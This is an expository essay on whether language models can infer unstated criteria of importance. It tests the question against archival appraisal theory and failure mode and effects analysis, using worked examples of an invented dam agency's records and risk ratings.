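# Can language models infer unstated criteria of importance? Tests against records appraisal and failure-mode analysis

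## What it means to infer an unstated criterion of importance

People use language models to sort through more material than they have time to read. Their instructions often ask for whatever is important without saying what makes something important, as in "Flag the important files in this folder." Someone who sends that request hopes the model will infer the criterion and pick the files that an expert in the sender's position would pick.

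Suppose the folder holds the files on a museum's main hall. Among several hundred items are letters from 1908 about how the museum acquired a carving, an email in which a manager asks a contractor to stop putting complaints in writing, a maintenance log with two entries about a slipping hoist brake, and many catering invoices. A museum archivist would flag the letters. A litigator preparing for a dispute with the contractor would flag the email, because it bears on who knew what and when. A safety engineer would flag the log entries, even if the brake hasn't hurt anyone. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines severity as the worst injury or damage that a failure could ultimately cause, and a hoist failure over a public hall could cause serious harm.

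All three have done what the instruction asked, and their lists may have nothing in common. Colleagues within one profession can face a similar problem, and *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, 2026) describes it at Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum. Two old records may look alike, but one belongs in a class of research material that the museum keeps, and the other in a class of agency history that goes to the national archives. The choice affects how curators and outside researchers can use the record, and the catalogue description may not indicate this.

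### Underspecified instructions and tacit criteria

The flagging request is underspecified, meaning that it omits requirements the asker cares about, so several inconsistent answers would all comply with it. This definition follows *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), whose running example is a set of instructions for a travel adviser that covers tone, budgets and the traveller's interests but leaves out visas. An itinerary with no visa reminder follows all the instructions, but border officials may still turn the traveller back. An omission counts only if the asker cares about the result. If the asker doesn't care whether the list of flagged files is alphabetical, leaving out the order does not make the request underspecified.

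A tacit criterion is a consideration that experts act on but do not state, and may be unable to state. Tacitness differs from underspecification, which describes a message rather than expertise, and either can occur without the other. Someone writing a short instruction may not think to mention a requirement that is stated in a published manual. Conversely, an expert can write ten careful pages of instructions and still leave out something that guides her choices every day.

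### Written, statable and inarticulable criteria

It helps to sort criteria by how near they are to being on paper.

Experts have already written down some criteria. Archives use a retention schedule, an approved list of record classes that says how long to keep each class and what to do with it afterwards. New Zealand agencies call this a disposal authority. Engineers have rating scales. A model may have learned such documents in training, or the user can attach them. Written criteria still need interpreting. When Watkins and Twist tried to match Te Papa's catalogue to the disposal authorities by shared words, they found that "donation" could mean a gift of money in one place and a new item for the collection in another.

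Other criteria are missing from the documents only because nobody has asked. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls one version of this "mismatched salience". He was studying why Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter. The experienced scientist does not realise that the newcomer needs telling about some of them, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. A team in Glasgow obtained values in the Russian range only in 1999, after the two groups had spent weeks in each other's laboratories. At Te Papa, a single question from a reader of the museum's post, about what had counted as a failure, brought out a consideration the post had left out. The museum has an active programme of research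 into provenance (where objects came from and how the museum got them), so some records may matter for longer than their descriptions suggest.

Experts apply the remaining criteria but cannot put them into words even when asked. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard formulation, "we can know more than we can tell", which Charles Lowney quotes in a 2011 review for the journal of the Polanyi Society. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of taxonomists, who learn to classify new insects through years of practice and acquire knowledge that no book could have taught them. He also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones these were.

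That result complicates testing a model against experts. An expert may sincerely misdescribe her own criteria, so her decisions are more reliable evidence of them than her explanations.

The boundaries between these layers move. Collins points out that scientists come to recognise, and then explain, habits whose importance they had not noticed. In a later book, which Stephen Henry reviews in the same issue of the Polanyi Society's journal, Collins argues that the only tacit knowledge that must stay tacit is the kind that rests on social and cultural judgments that vary with context. Judgments about what a society will want to remember seem to be of this kind, which gives some reason to doubt that any appraisal manual could ever be complete.

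The inarticulable layer is harder to measure than to define. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, divide people's preferences among texts into a part that a program can check, a part that written rubrics can capture, and a remainder that appears only when a model is trained directly on their choices. They call the remainder a gap and decline to claim that it is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

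### Why records appraisal and failure analysis make good tests

Appraisal means deciding whether records have lasting value and how long to keep them. Yun and Weber (2026), in *Selecting and Appraising Archives and Manuscripts*, call it a "balancing act" between that value, the archive's mission, the records' likely usefulness to researchers and the resources available to care for them. Once a retention schedule exists, staff assign individual records to its classes, which is called sentencing.

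Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a method for finding the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to deal with first. The guide *FMEA* from ASQ, a professional association for quality management, describes how a team ranks failures by how serious their consequences are, how often they occur and how easy they are to detect.

Both professions publish criteria, so a tester knows what a model could have learned from books. Appraisers also leave schedules and sentenced files, and engineers leave completed worksheets, which the tester can compare with the model's choices. Experts in both fields are known to disagree. Yun and Weber write that assigning value is subjective and that archivists bring their own worldview to it. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists quotes Luciana Duranti's objection to judging records by the importance of the office that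 created them, which she thinks excludes the "powerless transactions" that might illuminate the wider society. In failure-mode analysis, the Department of Defense combined severity with probability of occurrence, while ASQ adds ease of detection and warns that a lack of data can make the three-part assessment unreliable. A tester can use such disagreement as a baseline, since a model that differs from one expert no more than a second expert does has not clearly failed.

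Engineers have also tried to leave less unwritten. The Department of Defense told contractors to make every effort to record all their ground rules and assumptions before an analysis began. It also let them add more if requirements changed, acknowledging that the initial list might be incomplete.

### Recall, inference and coincidence

Suppose the archivist is the one asking about the museum folder, and the model puts the 1908 letters at the top. It could have done this in three ways.

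A model could rank old letters about an institution's acquisitions as highly as an archivist does for any of three reasons. It may recall the doctrine, found in archival manuals, that records of how an institution acquired its holdings are worth keeping. It may infer the letters' importance from a cue in the same folder, such as a memo about a project to trace the origins of colonial-era objects. Or the agreement may be a coincidence. Old signed letters strike almost anyone as important, so the model's salience, meaning what it treats as important when it has no criteria to go on, may happen to match the archivist's judgment.

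All three give the same list. Only the ranking based on the memo counts as inferring the unstated criterion, because only it depends on evidence about this asker and this folder. If the memo were replaced with a notice that safety inspectors want everything relating to the hoist, the maintenance log should move to the top of an inferred ranking, while a ranking based on doctrine or general salience would stay the same.

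Recall involves inference too, because a model has to recognise a task as archival before it can apply archival doctrine. Most real answers probably mix the two, as human experts' answers do. The workable approach is therefore to measure how much the ranking changes when the cues change.

In an ordinary setting, it hardly matters whether a model infers the unstated criterion, because doctrine and common sense were formed on such settings and will usually be right. It matters more at places like Te Papa, where the model often chose classes that were defensible on paper but missed what the provenance programme made important. However, for cultural and privacy reasons, the museum withheld provenance notes and the names of associated people and places from the model, and those fields might have contained hints of the programme's interests. A model cannot infer a criterion from cues it never receives,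 so these misjudgments are weak evidence about its ability to infer one.

A model that fills gaps out of habit can seem to be inferring what a speaker means until the setting changes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on building instructions from two speakers. "Pragmatic Pia" left gaps for context to fill, and the models filled them as she intended in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases. With "Literal Lisa", the contextually plausible reading was often wrong, but the models still tended towards it, and some of their actions were erratic. The trials with Pia alone would have suggested that the models were reading the speaker, when they were partly filling gaps in the usual way.

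Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though they come from models that have since been replaced. In 41.1% of cases, those models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, which vary little between tasks, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. Criteria of importance are mostly conditional. The models' guesses also changed between versions. Given the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim after one update. This change can only have come from the model's defaults.

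Researchers have some ways to separate the routes through study design. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked a model to write down the steps that expert mathematics tutors follow when a pupil makes a mistake. In one condition the model could use only its training, and in others it also saw conversations containing the experts' actual replies, so any gain had to come from those conversations. Spangher and colleagues checked for memory by comparing texts from before and after their model's training cutoff. That comparison can detect whether a model has seen a particular item, but not whether it is recalling doctrine, because doctrine in archives and engineering is decades old and will be in the training data whatever the date of the test items.

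### Level differences and order differences

When a model's judgments do not match the experts', the mismatch can take two forms. A level difference means that the model scores everything higher or lower than the experts do. An order difference means that it ranks the items differently. Take three invented faults in the museum's hoist, with severity scored from 1 to 10:

| Fault | Experts | Model A | Model B |
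|---|---|---|---|
| Brake slips | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Warning light fails | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Cover rattles | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Model A scores every item two points higher than the experts do, but a repair crew following its scores would still fix the brake first, as the experts would. Subtracting two from each score removes the disagreement. Model B's average score matches the experts', but a crew following its scores would start with the warning light. Adding or subtracting a constant would not change that order. Model B's error is more likely than Model A's to mean that the model is applying a different criterion, although with only a few items, some differences in ranking will be noise.

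In archives, a model that keeps everything too long shows a level difference, and one that keeps the catering invoices while discarding the acquisition letters shows an order difference. The reader who questioned Watkins and Twist was asking about a level difference: whether the errors tended towards keeping too much or discarding too much. The reply described neither tendency. The usual error was choosing a defensible class that missed the wider context.

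Differences in rating level matter because many decisions depend on a fixed cut-off. FMEA teams often multiply the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection into a risk priority number, and in ASQ's worked example, a manufacturer of packaged tablets acts to bring every number below 125. If experts rate a failure 5, 5 and 4, it scores 100 and needs no action, but a model that rates it one point higher on each scale gets 6 × 6 × 5, or 180, which is high enough to trigger action.

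Because the ratings are multiplied, a model that rates everything higher than the experts by the same amount can even rank the failures in a different order. Suppose the experts rate one failure 4, 3 and 3, for a product of 36, and another 8, 2 and 2, for a product of 32. If the model adds one point to every rating, the products become 80 and 81, and the second failure now ranks first. A tester who compared only the final rankings would wrongly conclude that the model weighs the failures differently from the experts, when it only scored everything one point too high.

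## How archivists and records managers decide what to keep

No large institution can keep all its records. Schellenberg (1956), in the US National Archives bulletin *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, argued that governments cannot afford the space and staff to keep everything they produce, and that scholars cannot find their way through so much material. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, notes that the US federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. Archivists have disagreed for a century about who should choose what survives, and on what grounds. Their positions matter for testing a model because each would lead to different choices from the same folder.

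### Jenkinson: the archivist should not choose

Sir Hilary Jenkinson, who became deputy keeper of Britain's Public Record Office, published his *Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922. He cited an estimate that the records of the First World War were as bulky as everything the office already held. He still thought archivists should not choose which of them to keep.

Jenkinson's argument starts from how records are made. A clerk writes a letter to get something done, not to inform historians, and Jenkinson called the resulting quality impartiality. Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, points out that Jenkinson did not mean clerks are honest. A clerk may lie to a supplier, but the letter is still good evidence of how the office treated its suppliers. Records also depend on one another, since a single decision usually leaves traces in many documents. An archivist who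 pulls out the interesting ones breaks those links, and what remains reflects the archivist's taste. In a passage Tschan quotes, Jenkinson said he wanted to keep out "an element of his personal judgment". He also thought nobody could know what future historians would want.

He therefore left the office that made the records to decide what to destroy, guided only by its own business needs. His "Golden Rule" was that if an accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor should be able to carry on the work just by reading the files. The archivist could advise on good filing and weed out exact copies.

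The obvious objection is that an office may finish with its files long before anyone else needs them. W. Kaye Lamb, a Canadian archivist whom Hohmann discusses, agreed that records managers should reduce the volume of records early but did not want administrators to decide alone, because they take a shorter view of history. Jenkinson had no full answer to this. Late in his career he accepted that selection for research was inevitable, though he still denied that it was the archivist's job. Hohmann defends his view as incomplete rather than wrong, because Jenkinson made it clear that every selection loses something. Jenkinson's distrust of experts also has some support. The German archivist Hans Booms set up committees to review a plan for documenting society, and complained that the historians always rated the records most useful to their own research as the most important.

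### Schellenberg: value to other people

Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives thought selecting records was central to the archivist's work. He distinguished a record's primary value, its use to the agency that made it, from its secondary value, its lasting use to other agencies and the public. Archivists keep records for their secondary value.

He then divided secondary value into evidential value, which comes from what records show about how the agency was organised and what it did, and informational value, which comes from what they show about the people, places and events the agency dealt with. A census return has a good deal of informational value but little evidential value, because it reveals hardly anything about the census office. Schellenberg did not use "evidential" to mean reliable as evidence. An authentic parking receipt has almost no evidential value in his sense,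 because the matter it proves is trivial.

The two kinds of value call for different tests. Schellenberg wanted archivists to keep a minimum of evidence about every agency, even if they could foresee no use for it. For informational value, Schellenberg set three tests:

1. Uniqueness: does the same information exist elsewhere in as full and usable a form?
2. Form: is the information concentrated, legible and well arranged?
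3. Importance: who would want it, and for what?

Importance comes last because it belongs to what he called "the realm of the imponderable", while an archivist can settle the other two by checking facts. The US census illustrates the order. Published statistics would be enough for most scholars, but historians need names to trace how particular nationality groups moved around the country, and only the original returns include them. The National Archives kept the returns from 1790 to 1880.

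Critics attacked the reliance on future research. Booms called it "archival futurology", and the American archivist Gerald Ham wrote that it made the archivist "nothing more than a weathervane". In *Exploring the Black Box*, Boles and Young (1985) objected that Schellenberg took his categories from a 1943 law defining US federal records and assumed that a government ought to document itself. An archive that exists mainly to document other organisations has no such duty, so for it evidential value is just information about one more topic.

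The complaint about forecasting applies only to informational value, since the evidential test requires no forecast. Schellenberg had also conceded much of what Boles and Young would later argue. He wrote that appraisal standards can never be exact and that different archives may properly judge similar records differently. He thought complete consistency undesirable, because diverse judgments spread the work of preservation among institutions. He told archivists to seek advice when they lacked the knowledge to judge importance. When the General Accounting Office offered the National Archives more than 65,000 cubic feet of records, the archives consulted its own subject specialists and then outside experts in military history, western history and public administration.

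If Schellenberg is right about consistency, two archivists can disagree about a record without either making a mistake.

### Cook: judge the function before the records

Around 1990, Terry Cook and his colleagues at the National Archives of Canada introduced macroappraisal, which starts with what a government does rather than the documents it leaves. The archivist studies an agency's purpose, how it works and how it deals with citizens, and decides which of its functions deserve documenting. The archivist then looks for records of those functions and examines them more closely, a step called microappraisal.

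When appraising the records of an agency that pays disability pensions, an archivist following Schellenberg's evidential test might start with the minutes in which senior officials set the rules. A macroappraiser might start with the appeals, where claimants challenged the rules and officials had to defend them. According to a passage in the dictionary of the Society of American Archivists, macroappraisal looks for value in society's own values rather than in what the state dictates or the latest trends in historical research. The archivist infers those values from how citizens and the state interact.

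Tschan reports two objections to macroappraisal. Terry Eastwood, a Canadian archival scholar, asked what a function is supposed to be important in relation to. Luciana Duranti argued that choosing records by their source is still choosing them by content, because it assumes that a good source produces good content. If they are right, macroappraisal still requires a value judgment, but at a higher level. Cook wrote that archivists bring theories of value to records, and he did not claim that the value was already there. The better defence of macroappraisal is therefore that it makes archivists accountable, because they have to state which functions they think matter and others can dispute the choice.

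Another critic, Elizabeth Diamond, assumed that Cook's approach would measure value by what administrative historians find important. Cook (1999), in *What Is Past Is Prologue*, replied that she had confused method with theory. An archivist has to research an agency's history to appraise its records, but the appraisal is not done for administrative historians.

Macroappraisal remains in use. Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records* describes a modernised version that still prioritises the context in which officials created a record over its content.

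### Boles and Young: the factors archivists weigh

Frank Boles and Julia Marks Young, who had both worked on university records at the University of Michigan, wanted to describe how archivists appraise records. They compared the process to a black box in which archivists combine various values to reach a decision. They sorted the considerations into three groups. The first is the value of the information, which depends on who created the records and why, what they contain and who might use them. The second is the costs of retention, which cover storage, processing, conservation and help for readers. The third is the political and procedural implications of the recommendation, such as whether a decision will offend a powerful donor or set an awkward precedent.

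They illustrated the scheme with 92 linear feet of letters from the deans of Michigan's Medical School, dating from 1915 to 1959. The archivist expected the letters to be useful for a biography of one prominent dean, but they had a three-year gap at the critical point, and he rarely explained his opinions or motives. The series also included letters to the dean's office from doctors selling their practices and towns looking for a doctor, which gave a unique picture of medicine in small communities. Between half and two-thirds of the series was routine paper, scattered throughout. The archive paid staff to go through much of the series item by item, reasoning that removing the routine paper would save on storage and make the rest easier to search. The staff removed 50 of the 92 feet.

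Boles and Young developed their scheme after the archive had processed these letters, so the case illustrates the scheme but does not test it. The scheme also doesn't weight its factors, so an archivist could use the same factors to justify keeping the letters or destroying them. Boles and Young replied that the weights should come from each archive's collecting policy, but admitted that most such policies amounted to "a perpetual hunting license for records". They hoped that scales of some kind might eventually measure the factors, but warned against reducing the scheme to a checklist, because the factors affect one another.

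### Appraising five records

In practice, archivists and records managers combine parts of these approaches. Suppose a state archivist is appraising papers from an invented agency, the Rivers Board, which runs dams. She has five items:

- the signed minutes of a 1974 meeting at which the Board decided to lower its reservoirs before storms;
- a regional office's photocopy of those minutes, with an engineer's notes in the margin;
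- a note from 1978 that reads, in full, "Agreed. Go ahead tonight.";
- two boxes of letters from the public in 1978 and 1979, mostly asking for a claim form;
- forty boxes of payment vouchers from the same two years.

The Board's retention schedule has six relevant classes:

| Class | Period and fate |
|---|---|
| Signed board minutes | Keep permanently |
| Reference copies | Destroy when no longer needed |
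| Orders and safety advice on operating dams | Keep permanently |
| Routine messages | Destroy when no longer needed |
| Enquiries from the public | Destroy two years after reply |
| Payment records | Destroy after seven years |

She starts with the function that produced each item. Schellenberg suggested asking which units make the decisions, which functions are substantive, and which records show direction rather than routine execution. Running dams is a substantive function of the Board, but paying bills is not, because every agency does it. The minutes and vouchers are easy to place, but the note's text doesn't show what it is about. Its file number puts it with the operating papers for one dam, and it is dated the night staff opened the gates and flooded a village downstream.

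She then checks whether anyone still needs the items for legal or business reasons. The seven-year period in which auditors could ask for the vouchers is over. The note and the letters might matter to a compensation claim, so she asks the Board's lawyers, who confirm that the last claim has closed. If one were still open, she would have to keep the relevant papers even if the schedule allowed her to destroy them. According to Schellenberg's *Disposition of Federal Records*, an agency that has finished with its records can destroy them, schedule them for later destruction, move them to intermediate storage if they have temporary value, or transfer them to an archive if their value will last.

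Next, she looks for duplicates and related holdings. The photocopy repeats the minutes except for the engineer's notes in the margin, which warn that people downstream would have too little time to get out. She can find this warning nowhere else. Boles and Young would have her judge an annotated copy by what the annotations add. She also rings the county library and learns that no copies of the local newspaper survive from 1978. That makes the letters the fullest account of the flood by people who lived through it, because many people who wrote to ask for a form also described what they had lost.

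The archivist then considers cost and likely use. The letters take up little space, but they contain addresses and medical details, so the archive will have to restrict access for some years. Former villagers already write to the archive asking about the flood. The vouchers would need twenty times as much shelving, and nobody has ever asked for them.

The schedule must now change, because its class for public enquiries would send the letters for destruction. The archivist drafts a new class, permanent correspondence about major floods, and submits it for approval. Approval matters because a schedule is also a legal authority to destroy records. US federal agencies, for example, may dispose of records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Bailey's *Turning Macro-appraisal Decisions into Archival Holdings* describes the method archivists in Canada use to turn their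 macroappraisal decisions into formal terms for transferring records.

Finally she sentences the five items:

| Record | Decision | Reason from the schedule | Reason from knowledge of the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed minutes | Keep | Signed minutes are permanent | None needed |
| Annotated photocopy | Keep | Safety advice is permanent | The notes are the only trace of the warning |
| Four-word note | Keep | Orders on operating dams are permanent | The file number and date link it to the flood |
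| Letters | Keep | None until she adds the new class | No newspaper survives, and former villagers ask about the flood |
| Vouchers | Destroy | Seven years have passed | None needed |

Someone who had only the original schedule and a quick description of each item would probably keep the minutes and destroy everything else. Destroying the photocopy and the note would be a classification mistake, since the schedule already had the right rule for them. For the letters, the rule itself was wrong. A model that destroyed them would have followed its written instructions correctly, so a tester should not count that error as a failure to understand the schedule.

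### When the value is outside the text

The four-word note is an extreme case of a problem Schellenberg thought was common. Policies often grow out of particular transactions, so the papers that record them are filed among routine ones, and nobody may recognise them as policy at the time. Officials settle other important matters by telephone and leave little on paper. He called it "a curious anomaly" that the more important a matter is, the less likely it is to be completely documented. A model that judges importance by how fully or formally a document discusses something would therefore tend to miss some of the most important records.

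Some records have value only in bulk. Schellenberg's example was the records of the General Land Office, which together show how public land passed into private hands and how Americans settled the West. A single land application may interest a family historian, but a model rating applications one at a time could reasonably score each as trivial, and the whole series would be lost.

Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, summary or log is a record depends on the circumstances in which it was created, maintained and used, including whether officials relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. Meeting notes that an employee has an AI system produce just to jog her memory are probably not a record, but they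 probably are one if she sends them to colleagues or they serve as the official account of the meeting.

The guidance also covers logs of what employees type into an AI system. An agency may keep such logs without making them federal records. If its security department then captures one employee's log and uses it in an investigation, that log becomes a record. The log's text stays the same, so nobody could determine its status just by reading it.

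A document can be a record without having lasting value. Under the guidance, an agency can destroy a record it needs for less than 180 days as soon as it has finished with it, unless a legal or financial obligation requires keeping it. For records needed longer, the retention period depends on what the AI system helped to produce. A final report falls under the schedule for reports, whether a person or an AI system drafted it. To decide whether a document is a record and how long to keep it, an appraiser therefore needs to know how people used it.

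### Criteria that schedules usually leave out

A schedule works well for recording things that stay the same, such as an agency's functions and legal duties. It is most likely to omit criteria that depend on facts outside the agency or facts that change after officials approve the schedule.

- **Other institutions' holdings.** Schellenberg's uniqueness test requires comparing a record with everything else on the subject, including newspapers, private papers and other archives. Boles and Young more modestly limited the comparison to material the archivist holds, has seen or has scheduled. In either case, much of the comparison depends on what one person happens to know.
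- **Expected research.** Archivists learn what readers want partly by answering their questions. Boles and Young included current research trends among their factors, but they noted that one can imagine a use for almost any record. An archivist has to decide which uses are likely enough to pay for, and that estimate changes as research does.
- **Community interests.** People may need records that an agency regards as routine, as the flooded villagers did. Te Papa's provenance research creates a similar need. Macroappraisal directs attention to citizens' dealings with the state, but somebody still has to know which communities are concerned and what they care about.
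- **Consequences of transfer.** Boles and Young acknowledged that an archive might keep all of a university vice president's papers, whatever their bulk, because the goodwill is worth more than the shelf space. Transfer can also expose people whom the records discuss, so Michigan closed its Medical School's faculty minutes and search committee records until twenty years after their creation. Each such decision sets a precedent for the next department. Archivists have good reason not to put some of these considerations in writing, especially those about who has influence.

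## How engineers decide which failures matter most

An FMEA records more of the experts' judgment than an archival appraisal usually does. The engineers enter their ratings for each possible failure in its own row of a worksheet. A reader can see that they rated a failure 10 for severity, but usually not why they chose 10 rather than 8.

Barsalou (2022) writes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that a US military standard first described failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

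### Filling in the worksheet

Suppose the Rivers Board, an invented dam agency, wants to analyse a gate that lets water out of a reservoir. It forms a team from several departments, because the gate's designers may not know what the maintenance crew finds in winter. The team starts by identifying the gate's functions, which are to open when the control room orders it to and to stay shut the rest of the time.

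The team then lists failure modes, the ways the gate could fail to perform a function. The Department of Defense told analysts to check each function against a list of typical failures, such as operating too early, failing to start on time and failing to stop. For example, a gate that fails to start stays shut in a storm, while one that operates too early opens in dry weather, when people may be fishing below the dam.

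For each failure mode, the team works out the effects at successive levels of the system. If the gate stays shut, no water gets through it. One level up, the reservoir keeps rising, and eventually water may pour over the top of the dam and flood the village. The team also looks for causes, such as seized motor bearings. Barsalou points out that what counts as a cause depends on where the analysis starts. The Board would list a seized bearing as a cause, but the motor's manufacturer would list it as a failure mode.

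The same chain appears in a real product, Takata's recalled airbags, which Renu (2025) uses as an illustration in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*. The failure mode was an inflator that exploded in a crash. The cause was an unsuitable chemical that could react explosively after long exposure to heat, and the effect was metal fragments flying at the passengers. Nobody predicted the failure during design. Manufacturers later recalled 67 million airbags, and 26 people reportedly died.

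Next, the team records the controls that already exist. Prevention controls make the cause less likely, and detection controls find the problem before it does harm. Only then does the team rate the failure, giving a higher detection rating the harder it is to detect:

| Column | Entry for the gate |
|---|---|
| Function | Open when the control room orders it |
| Failure mode | Gate stays shut |
| End effect | Water overtops the dam and floods the village |
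| Cause | Motor bearings seize |
| Prevention control | Crew greases the bearings every year |
| Detection control | Crew lifts the gate slightly every month |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Occurrence (O) | 2 |
| Detection (D) | 3 |

Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number (RPN) of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. The team sorts the worksheet by RPN, adds controls for the failures at the top and rates those failures again. More frequent greasing might lower the occurrence rating, and weekly tests might lower the detection rating. The severity rating rarely changes without a new design. In Barsalou's example, a university planning student housing was worried about expensive renovations, and it cut the severity rating from 7 to 3 by choosing interiors that were easy to rearrange.

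### How much depends on the wording

The Department of Defense sorted failures into four severity categories:

| Category | What the failure may cause |
|---|---|
| I, Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the weapon system |
| II, Critical | Severe injury, or major damage that costs the mission |
| III, Marginal | Minor injury, or minor damage that delays or weakens the mission |
| IV, Minor | No injury or damage, but an unscheduled repair |

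Almost any heavy machine "may" kill someone, so a cautious analyst could put half a worksheet in Category I, while a colleague would first want a believable account of how the death would happen. The scale also gives no figure separating major from minor damage. If a flood washed out the village graveyard, the repairs might cost little, and the analyst would have to decide whether that made the damage minor. The standard let contractors write their own descriptions where the scale's did not fit, but the customer had to approve them.

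Ten-point scales are finer but have the same difficulty. Barsalou describes one that rates a failure 10 if it may endanger somebody without warning. If the Board installed a flood siren, the team might argue for a lower rating, even though the houses would flood just as badly.

Words for frequency can be just as misleading. Suppose the gate's motor fails twice in every million hours of running, and 30% of those failures are seized bearings. The Department of Defense suggested calling a failure mode "frequent" if it made up more than 20% of the item's overall probability of failure. Read literally, this definition makes seized bearings a frequent failure, even though they would happen about once in 190 years of continuous running. Someone who didn't know the definition would probably rate them at the opposite end of the scale.

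### The older criticality number

Where failure data existed, the Department of Defense wanted analysts to calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

- λ (lambda) is how often the part fails. For the gate's motor, this is 2 per million hours.
- α (alpha) is the share of those failures that take this particular form, here 0.3.
- β (beta) is the probability that the failure, once it happens, leads to the loss in question. The team puts this at 0.5, because a stuck gate causes a flood only if there is a storm.
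- t is the operating time, here a flood season of 1,000 hours.

The result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.0003, so the Board should expect seized bearings to cause about three floods in 10,000 seasons.

Severity does not appear in the formula. Analysts calculate C separately within each severity category, then plot the results on a grid with severity along one side. In the standard's example, a part has two Category II failure modes, with criticality numbers of 1.08 and 0.72 per million hours, which the analyst adds to get 1.80. The analyst leaves out the part's Category IV failure mode, even though it accounts for half of the part's failures, so frequent minor failures do not raise the Category II total.

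The criticality number is less objective than it looks. The standard describes β as the analyst's judgment and defines "probable loss" as a β above 0.10 and below 1.00. Two analysts who agreed that a flood was probable could therefore calculate criticality numbers for the gate that differ by a factor of almost ten, from just over 0.00006 to just under 0.0006. Failure rates also involve choices. The same worked example starts with a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours and multiplies it by factors for the part's application, environment and quality, which raises the rate to 7.2. The environment factor alone is 40.

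The Department of Defense accepted this, and advised using the numbers only to indicate relative priorities. It withdrew the standard in 1998.

### Why multiplying the ratings causes trouble

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the product of three ratings like S, O and D "nonsense squared". Each rating only puts failures in order. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Multiplying rates, probabilities and hours makes sense because on those scales zero means none and 0.4 is twice 0.2.

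Adding one point to every rating can reorder the failures, and so can labelling the same ten levels 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, even though the team's judgments stay the same. A deadly and constant failure that inspectors always catch would drop from 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 to 9 × 9 × 0 = 0. It would then rank below a failure that is nearly harmless, rare and easy to catch, which would drop from 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

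The RPN scale also has large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that the next value below 1,000 is 900, followed by 810. If occurrence and detection are both 8, one more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN, but if both are 2, it adds 4. A difference of 50 between two RPNs therefore has no fixed meaning.

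Ties cause more practical harm. Suppose the heater in the dam's control room sometimes breaks down, and the team rates it 3 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Its RPN is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, the same as for the gate that could flood the village. Using the car industry's own scales, Wheeler found two very different failures that both score 360. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it during design. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but impossible to catch at that stage.

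Wheeler goes too far in concluding that RPNs are useless. If one failure is at least as bad as another on all three ratings and worse on at least one, its RPN will be higher however the team numbers the levels, as long as it doesn't use zero. The ranking becomes arbitrary when each failure is worse than the other on some rating, which is also when a team most needs help.

Engineers had ways around this. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older car-industry method required teams to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A reader of Wheeler's column described sorting failures into three bands by severity and using the RPN only within each band. A tester who looked only at the RPNs on that reader's worksheets would get the order of repairs wrong.

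Wheeler's own solution is to write the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sort the codes, so that a cosmetic flaw never outranks a lethal one. Another reader questioned whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. Ranking 811 higher is difficult to defend, because it describes a severe failure that almost never happens and is easy to catch, while 799 describes one that is slightly less severe but happens constantly and is very hard to detect.

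Engineers can also add the ratings, an option included in the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812. Addition works if each extra point represents multiplication by the same factor, such as ten times as many failures, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The gate would score 15 and the heater 12. The totals include every whole number from 3 to 30, but as many as 75 combinations of ratings share a single total. Ciani and colleagues compared several such formulas and concluded that none removes all the faults of the RPN without creating others.

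### Action Priority

Car makers replaced the multiplication with a table. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and the German car industry association (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook. Suppliers had been using one set of rating tables for American customers and another for European ones, which caused confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The two bodies set out to align the tables but revised the whole method. Teams still rate S, O and D from 1 to 10, but they now look up the combination in a table to get an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low.

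For failures with a severity of 9 or 10, the table reads:

| Occurrence | D = 1 | D = 2–4 | D = 5–6 | D = 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

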